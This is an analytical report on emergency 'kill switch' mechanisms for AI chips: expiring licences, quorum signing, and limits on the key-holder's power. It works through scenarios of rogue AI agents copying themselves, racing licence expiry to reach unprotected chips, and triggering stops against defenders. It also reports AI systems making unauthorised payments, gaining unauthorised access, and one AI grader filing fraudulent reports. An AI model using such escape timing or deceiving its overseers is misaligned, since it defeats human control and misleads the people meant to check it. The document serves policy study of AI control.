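Today's gaming cards fail the first condition. Even companies that keep detailed records have had difficulty meeting the second. The unauthorised cryptocurrency payment took place on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of these dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.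 Nobody outside the home would have such transcripts for a self-hosted agent.

Outsiders can sometimes notice an agent's effects. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents reportedly made to a German coding wiki starting in mid-May. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees had known about the problem for weeks before Reuters revealed it. Fortune (2026) says agents requested one page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, leaving their queries and a user's access key in a public log. A website's log can show where requests came from, but it doesn't identify the GPU that ran the agent.

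An agent built on an open-weight model could copy itself quickly, because the new computer can download the public model file. At 200 megabits a second, a 15-gigabyte model takes ten minutes to download. The agent would only have to upload its instructions and memories, and 10 megabytes of those would take four seconds at 20 megabits a second. Finding another suitable computer, and renting it or breaking into it, would probably take much longer.

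For the third condition to hold,

time to notice + time to decide + time left on the licence < time to reach a chip without the mechanism

If noticing the agent took 60 days, deciding to stop it took one day, and the average licence had 3.5 days left, the agent would have 64.5 days to escape. Replacing seven-day licences with one-day licences would reduce this only to 61.5 days. If someone raised the alarm within an hour, the same change would cut the time from about 4.5 days to 1.5. Short licences are therefore useful mainly against an agent whose actions are obvious. The decision might also take longer than a day. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that in September 2026 experts were still considering who would decide when to use an emergency stop.

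### How fast the licences would run out

Assume that chips with the mechanism need a new licence every seven days, and that the expiry times are spread evenly through the week. If the authoriser stops renewing licences at noon on Monday, a seventh of these chips will have stopped by noon on Tuesday and half by the end of Thursday. The rest will stop by the following Monday. For all chips, including those without the mechanism:

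share stopped = share covered × (days since the refusal ÷ 7)

The last column of the table assumes that a rogue agent had 1,000 copies spread at random across all chips and made no more during the week.

| Share of chips covered | Stopped after 1 day | After 3.5 days | After 7 days | Copies still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 11% | 40% | 80% | 200 |
| 50% | 7% | 25% | 50% | 500 |
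| 10% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 900 |

Surviving copies could spread again. If they doubled every day, 200 copies would be back to 1,000 in a little over two days. With 99% coverage, only ten copies would survive, and they would need nearly a week. Even an incomplete stop would therefore allow time for other measures, and higher coverage would allow more. But if owners replaced a fifth of their remaining old gaming cards each year, it would take about seven years to reach 80% coverage. An agent that sought out older cards would also lose fewer copies than the table suggests.

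These figures assume that computers renew their licences only at the last moment. If they renewed every day, as an owner worried about internet blackouts might prefer, every chip would keep running for at least six days after the authoriser refused renewal, and all of them would stop on the seventh.

Shorter licences would make the stop faster but ordinary failures worse. With one-day licences, half the covered chips would stop within 12 hours of a refusal, but a two-day internet failure would stop every covered chip in the affected area. A seven-day licence would protect owners from most network failures but give a rogue agent up to a week to move.

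### One agent, many copies or a general emergency

When one home agent misbehaves, its owner will usually want to stop it and can unplug the computer. An outside override is useful only if the owner refuses, is away or doesn't know what is happening. The authoriser would then have to identify the right chip, which it could do under Petrie's firmware design but not under his main embedded design.

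Refusing a licence would also be slower than using a control on the machine itself. Lacsina reports in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* that Nvidia's new Sentry platform can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary. That speed makes it much better suited than a weekly licence to stopping a single agent, but such a product would help at home only if the owner installed it.

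A rogue agent with many copies presents a different problem, because it may be running on computers whose owners don't know it is there. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, playing senior US security officials, had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that one of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack. Refusing individual licences would also require a list of the affected chips.

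FlexHEG might avoid the need for such a list. If chips ran only approved models, an authority could withdraw approval from the model the rogue agent used. Every copy on a covered chip would stop, wherever it was, once the chip received the new rules. A copy that altered its weights to disguise itself would stop too. However, everyone else who used the same model would lose their agent, and copies small enough not to need approval would keep running.

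In a general emergency, the authorities might not know which agents were dangerous, or might want to stop them all. Petrie's embedded blocks suit this case best, since an authoriser can refuse everyone without identifying anyone. But a country acting alone could stop only the chips that depended on its authoriser. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The headline quotes the objection that American superintelligences would still overwhelm a country that had one. This is a good objection to a purely national switch, but it is weaker if several countries agree to use a switch together.

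Authorities would presumably deal with single misbehaving agents far more often than with general emergencies, and for single agents they already have other tools.

### Other ways to stop an agent

A bank can freeze the account an agent uses, and an email company can suspend the agent's mailbox. Both measures work whatever chip the agent runs on, and neither affects the owner's computer. They fail if the agent opens new accounts or uses someone else's, as the OpenAI model did with the cryptocurrency wallet.

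An internet provider can also disconnect the house. The agent would keep running, but it could do little harm to anyone outside unless it had another connection, such as the owner's phone. For one agent at a known address, this achieves most of what a chip stop would and could take minutes instead of days. Disconnecting thousands of copies in different countries would be much harder.

Cutting the power to a home would stop any computer without a battery, but it would also shut off the fridge and perhaps the heating. It makes more sense for data centres, and Vermeer suggests that authorities might do this to a group of them in some emergencies. Throttling a chip would be milder than stopping it, but it needs the same kind of control over the chip.

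These local measures would not be enough against an AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer's study gives reasons to doubt President Trump's claim about AI systems, quoted by Axios, that we "always have something to stop them". The study examined three methods the United States might use alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened a catastrophe.

The first was to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and many data centres might be similarly protected. Using this abroad would look like a nuclear attack, and other nuclear powers might respond in kind.

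The second was to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The large networks that form the internet's backbone could all do what Egypt's providers did in 2011. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these networks are probably based outside the United States.
- **Disabling the address book.** Thirteen root servers support the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day without the servers, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
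- **Disconnecting cables.** Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest, together with key undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could travel by other routes.

None of these would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied, so people would have to do that separately, without the internet. Expiring licences could help. While the shutdown kept the AI from spreading, its copies on covered chips would stop within a week as the chips' licences expired without renewal, but so would every honest owner's agent on those chips.

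Vermeer's third method was to use other AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. To win, such a program might have to be almost as independent as its opponent, which would make it hard to control. Its operators could give it whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power. A general chip stop would remove that advantage unless those data centres were exempt.

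Vermeer considered defensive AI more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative. He concluded that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and planning for it together. He did not assess chip licences, but suggested that future work might examine hardware-based options. The weakness of the alternatives is a good reason to study a chip stop, but it doesn't show that one would work.

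### The harm from a wide stop

A general chip stop would do less damage than shutting down the internet. Vermeer lists financial systems, public safety, traffic control and industrial equipment among the things that depend on the internet, and many of these would keep working if only AI chips stopped. But a stop that applied to every use could halt the GPUs in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar, which might delay a diagnosis or close an airport.

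An emergency stop would do more damage as people came to rely on agents. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that using such a switch could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience to be central to national AI strategy. For a hospital, this might mean keeping enough staff who can do an agent's work by hand. A person who relies on a home agent to manage their medicines would also need a back-up, but is less likely to have one.

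*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares the idea to the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. The comparison is helpful, but a refinery's sensors can measure a dangerous pressure directly, while a GPU's sensors can't measure an agent's intentions. Refinery engineers have also worked out in advance how to shut the process down safely, whereas nobody can predict what will happen when millions of different agents stop partway through their tasks.

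The authoriser could exempt hospitals and airports, or give them licences that lasted for months. But their chips would then keep running during the emergency, which would give a rogue agent a reason to break into their computers. More generous exemptions would give it more places to hide.

A wide stop could also disable the agents that people use to defend themselves. If a million home agents are watching for fraud and break-ins, and 1,000 rogue copies have already moved to chips without the mechanism, there are 1,000 defenders for each rogue copy. A stop that covers 80% of the defenders' chips would cut that ratio to 200 to one, and one that covers 99% would cut it to ten to one. Greater coverage helps if the stop comes before the rogue agent escapes, but does harm if it comes afterwards. Vermeer similarly argues that nuclear pulses would be worth using only if they hurt the AI more than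 they hurt people's ability to fight it.

### False alarms and sabotage

The authoriser would have to act on uncertain evidence. If a home agent is worth $5 a day to its owner, halting ten million of them for ten days would cost $500 million, not counting any damage to hospitals or transport. Suppose a rogue agent would otherwise do $100 billion of damage, and the stop had a one in five chance of preventing it. The stop would then save $20 billion on average in a real emergency, so it would be worth using if the chance that the emergency was real was above 2.5%.

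This is the strongest form of the safety case, because it justifies a stop even when the authorities think the alarm is probably false. But if they acted on alarms with a 2.5% chance of being real, 39 out of 40 stops would be unnecessary. After a few unnecessary stops, many owners would look for older or foreign chips, so the next stop would reach fewer machines.

An attacker, possibly with help from an AI model, might cause a stop by disabling the signing service. Misleading the people in charge might be easier. Forlini reports that on 6 October an AI model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. If the authoriser relied on AI monitors, similar reports could trigger an unnecessary stop or conceal an emergency until it was too late.

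Vermeer sees this danger in his own proposal for digital vermin. Ideally, he would give them a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against the vermin. A stop built into ordinary chips would carry the same risk. A rogue AI that had already moved to chips without the mechanism could trigger the stop and keep running, while disabling many of the agents working against it.

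## Ways to limit the key-holder's power

An emergency stop would be less open to sabotage and political misuse if nobody could aim it at one person or use it alone. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such limits into chips or the licence-signing process. Most of these limits make the stop less effective as well as harder to abuse.

### One signature for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made one such proposal in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. He would rather regulate AI by making people legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years, to give humanity time to prepare for more powerful AI.

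Under his plan, industrial AI hardware would run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would not be tied to a particular device, so the same ones would work on every chip.

Renewing every covered chip with the same file prevents a government from cutting off a single critic. The chips would send no individual requests for an authoriser to refuse, unlike chips with Petrie's security blocks. An owner could copy the file from a neighbour without saying who they were. During an internet blackout, one copy on a memory stick could renew every covered chip in a city.

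The plan also makes it harder for governments to exempt their own armed forces from a pause, which Buterin expects them to do if the pause relies on law alone. A signature that let an army's chips run would also work on everyone else's. The signers could still secretly give the signature to a favoured data centre, so he suggests that chips might also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can alter.

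However, the signers can't stop one rogue agent without stopping every covered chip. If an agent ran on 1,000 of ten million covered chips, a halt would stop 9,999 other chips for each one the agent used. Nobody would do that over one agent making unauthorised payments, so the plan suits only a general emergency. It also does nothing about smuggling, because a smuggled chip can use the same file.

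A shared signature can't contain each chip's nonce, so it would need a date or serial number instead. If each signature allowed seven days of running time, an owner could save the signatures for ten weeks while leaving spare chips idle, then run those chips for ten weeks after a halt. Petrie and Aarne note a similar problem with licences that count a chip's cycles. A secure clock inside the chip would prevent this stockpiling.

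### How many signers

Buterin's plan requires all three bodies to sign, but a quorum rule requires only some of the signers, such as any three out of five. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that applies such a rule to firmware updates. It checks each signature against a list of authorised keys and accepts the update once it has counted enough different signers. A chip could check licences the same way.

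With three-of-five signing, any three parties can issue a licence. Any three can also block one, because if three refuse, only two are left. In general,

refusals needed for a halt = number of signers − signatures required + 1

The last column of the table assumes that each signer independently fails to sign one week in 1,000, for example because of illness or a broken server, and that licences last a week with no grace period.

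| Signatures required | Refusals that cause a halt | Keys a thief needs to issue licences | Chance of an accidental halt in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | Practically none |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | Practically none |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 2 million |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | About 1 in 1,900 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 23% |
| 3 of 3 (Buterin) | 1 | 3 | 14% |

Requiring more signatures makes licences harder for owners to obtain and a halt easier to cause. Under Buterin's rule, any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI chips by refusing to sign or losing its key.

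In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result. All three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could decrypt the result and the association had to void the election. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the rerun would require only two of the three parts. That protects against the loss of one part but lets two trustees collude.

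A quorum of signers protects owners only if its members are independent. Egypt's main internet providers were separate companies in 2011, but the government still got them all to disconnect. If a halt required three of five signatures and three of the signers were based in one country, its government could cause a halt by ordering those three to sign.

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because it would create a single point of leverage that many states would reject. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence could be valid if any one of several major states signed it. A chip could then be halted only if all those states refused to sign. If China were among the signers, an American whose own government refused a licence could get one from China, but so could someone whose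 agent the American government had good reason to stop.

### Licences that continue unless people vote to stop them

Owners would be better protected if their chips kept working until a large majority voted for a halt. The chips would still need licences that expire, since an owner could block a stop order, but the signers could run servers that renewed the licences automatically every week unless the signers voted for a halt. If a licence needed two of five signatures, four signers would have to vote for a halt and switch off their renewals.

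If any two of several key-holders could authorize the chips to keep running, no single hostile government or broken server could halt them. However, a thief with two keys could keep every chip running, and so could a rogue AI that deceived two key-holders.

Aarne and Petrie propose that flexHEG chips, which check work against a set of rules, require more signatures to change the rules than to extend them. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. All of them would have to sign a new set of rules, but a majority or even a single approver could extend the current set. No state could then impose a restriction alone, and if one signature was enough for an extension, no state could halt everyone's chips by refusing to negotiate. However, the government least worried about a danger could block a rule against it. An approver might also agree to stricter rules in public, then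 secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

The internet already depends on expiring signatures from a quorum. A master key protects its address book, and key-holders from around the world normally meet every quarter for a ceremony to use it. When the pandemic kept them at home, ICANN, the organisation responsible for the key, warned of outages from July if nobody could hold a ceremony in time (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). A faulty safe had delayed the previous ceremony two months earlier (IANA, 2020, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*).

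Four key-holders posted their physical keys to staff, who stood in for them while they watched remotely. Murphy adds that the organisers planned to prepare nine months of signing keys instead of the usual three. This is good evidence that a quorum system can keep working in a crisis, but both measures would weaken a control on chips. Posting the keys gave one organisation's employees keys that independent people had held. If an authoriser similarly issued nine months of licences at once, it could not stop the owners' chips until those licences ran out.

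### Keys and powers that expire

Limiting how long a signing key is valid reduces the damage if someone steals it. But if the key expires while the chips still need licences and can't accept a new key, they all stop working.

Even experts find it hard to replace a key that many computers rely on. ICANN put off the first replacement of the internet's master key by a year, to October 2018, because many network operators had not updated their systems. The second took place on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain-name registry, the changeover went as planned but affected some systems, and ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. Home users would probably do worse than network operators, since a computer left unused during the changeover might have only the old key.

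To limit the authoriser's power, the licence requirement would also have to expire. A chip might require licences for five years and then work freely unless a quorum had signed an extension. The control would then end if the public lost interest. An owner could cheat by setting the computer's date forward, so the chip would need its own clock or a record of its running time. If the five years counted only running time, someone who used the chip eight hours a day would need licences for fifteen years.

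An expiry date on the emergency power to stop chips would prevent the power from lasting for the life of the chip if it were forgotten. But the key-holder would also lose the ability to stop older chips just as better models made those chips more useful to a rogue agent. The date would make no difference if legislators renewed the power every time without much debate.

Aarne and Petrie describe another limit, a "ratchet" that lets rules become looser but not stricter. The simplest version lets owners decline any update, so they would accept only those that gave them more freedom. This prevents harsher restrictions, but it also prevents anyone from forcing owners to fix a security flaw or respond to a new danger.

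### Equal rules and public refusals

A chip that checks rules locally does not have to report what its owner does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that such rules would generally be the same for everyone, so whoever set them could not easily single out one person.

Rules that apply to everyone could still single out a group. Aarne and Petrie warn that a voting majority could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. A rule against a particular open-weight model would likewise affect only its users. Local rules also can't stop most fraud, so an authority worried about it would want the power to refuse individual licences as well.

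If it had that power, a public log could expose its refusals. The log would have to include requests, because a missing licence doesn't prove that anyone refused it. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature is easy to show, while proving that a party did not sign would probably require evidence from every device containing its key. One possible system would work like this:

1. The owner's computer publishes its request in the log.
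2. The authoriser has an hour to publish either a licence or a signed refusal with reasons.
3. If it publishes neither, the log counts that as a refusal.
4. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect a deletion.

With a public log of refusals, an authority could no longer pass off 500 refusals as faulty graphics cards. But the log might show when people were at home, as frequent location checks would. Publishing only random numbers would help hide the owners, who could still prove which entries were theirs. Journalists could count the refusals, but they would not know whether all of them affected one political party unless the owners came forward.

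The log also wouldn't restart anyone's chip, and it might not deter refusals. India has to publish its internet shutdown orders, but it still shuts down the internet often. Publishing the log would help owners most where a court could order the authoriser to issue a licence within days.

### Leaving small machines out

The simplest protection for home users is to leave the mechanism out of their chips, so that no authoriser can stop the chips from running. Buterin would do this, and his target of a 90% cut in the world's computing power allows for it, because a tenth would keep running. He also thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer hardware.

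Aarne and Petrie also think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs. Intelligence agencies and inspectors would likely notice a state or large company using them in bulk. Criminals could use older cards that nobody could recall, so restricting new ones would achieve little. But they suggest a small tax on chips that can run any software, to steer most buyers towards limited devices such as game consoles. Someone who wanted a self-hosted agent would have to pay this tax.

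An exemption removes the emergency stop from the hardware where a self-hosted agent is most likely to run. The authorities would have to rely on banks, internet providers and the owner to stop a rogue agent on a gaming card. That may be acceptable while home agents are much weaker than those in data centres. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so he calls his own plan a stopgap.

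Governments may also want fewer chips in private hands. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that spreading AI chips among many small owners would make them much harder to bring together later. It suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and promoting cloud access. If a government applied this to powerful gaming cards, the exemption would still protect existing owners, but others might not be able to buy one.

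### Checking what is in the chip

All these safeguards depend on the chip containing the agreed mechanism and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that confirming this means checking both that the finished chip matches its published design and that the design has no backdoor. An ordinary owner can't do either. To examine a chip fully, specialists strip away as many as 100 layers and scan each one, which destroys the chip.

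Inspectors would therefore test a sample. Aarne and Petrie give the example of one device in every 1,000. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

1 − 0.999^(number of altered devices)

The chance that a random sample includes at least one altered device is 99% if 5,000 devices have been altered, 63% if 1,000 have, and only 1% if ten have. Sampling would therefore probably expose a backdoor in a whole product line, but not one in a few chips meant for particular people. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning devices to customers at random to make such targeting harder. They also propose letting independent researchers obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

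A backdoor in the design itself would be in every chip, but inspectors might not recognise it. Some people suspect, for example, that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors may need to run many tests while engineers are still designing the chip.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival groups of countries could design the mechanism together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different answers. A hidden permission in one processor would then be useless unless the other processor gave the same answer. But this is a form of two-of-two signing, so either side could halt the chip by making its processor disagree.

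Features that make a control hard to remove from a chip can also make it hard to inspect. Petrie and Aarne say that spreading a control throughout a chip, as in Petrie's design with thousands of security blocks, makes outside audits difficult. A separate processor with a published design would be easier to check, but it might also be easier for the owner to disable.

Even a perfect inspection covers only the chip as it left the factory. Petrie and Aarne's system would allow a signed update to change who approves later ones, so three of five signers could vote to give one of them sole control. They suggest requiring more signatures for larger changes. The manufacturer would also have to give up its usual power to sign firmware, because if Nvidia could still install an update alone, it could remove the quorum requirement.
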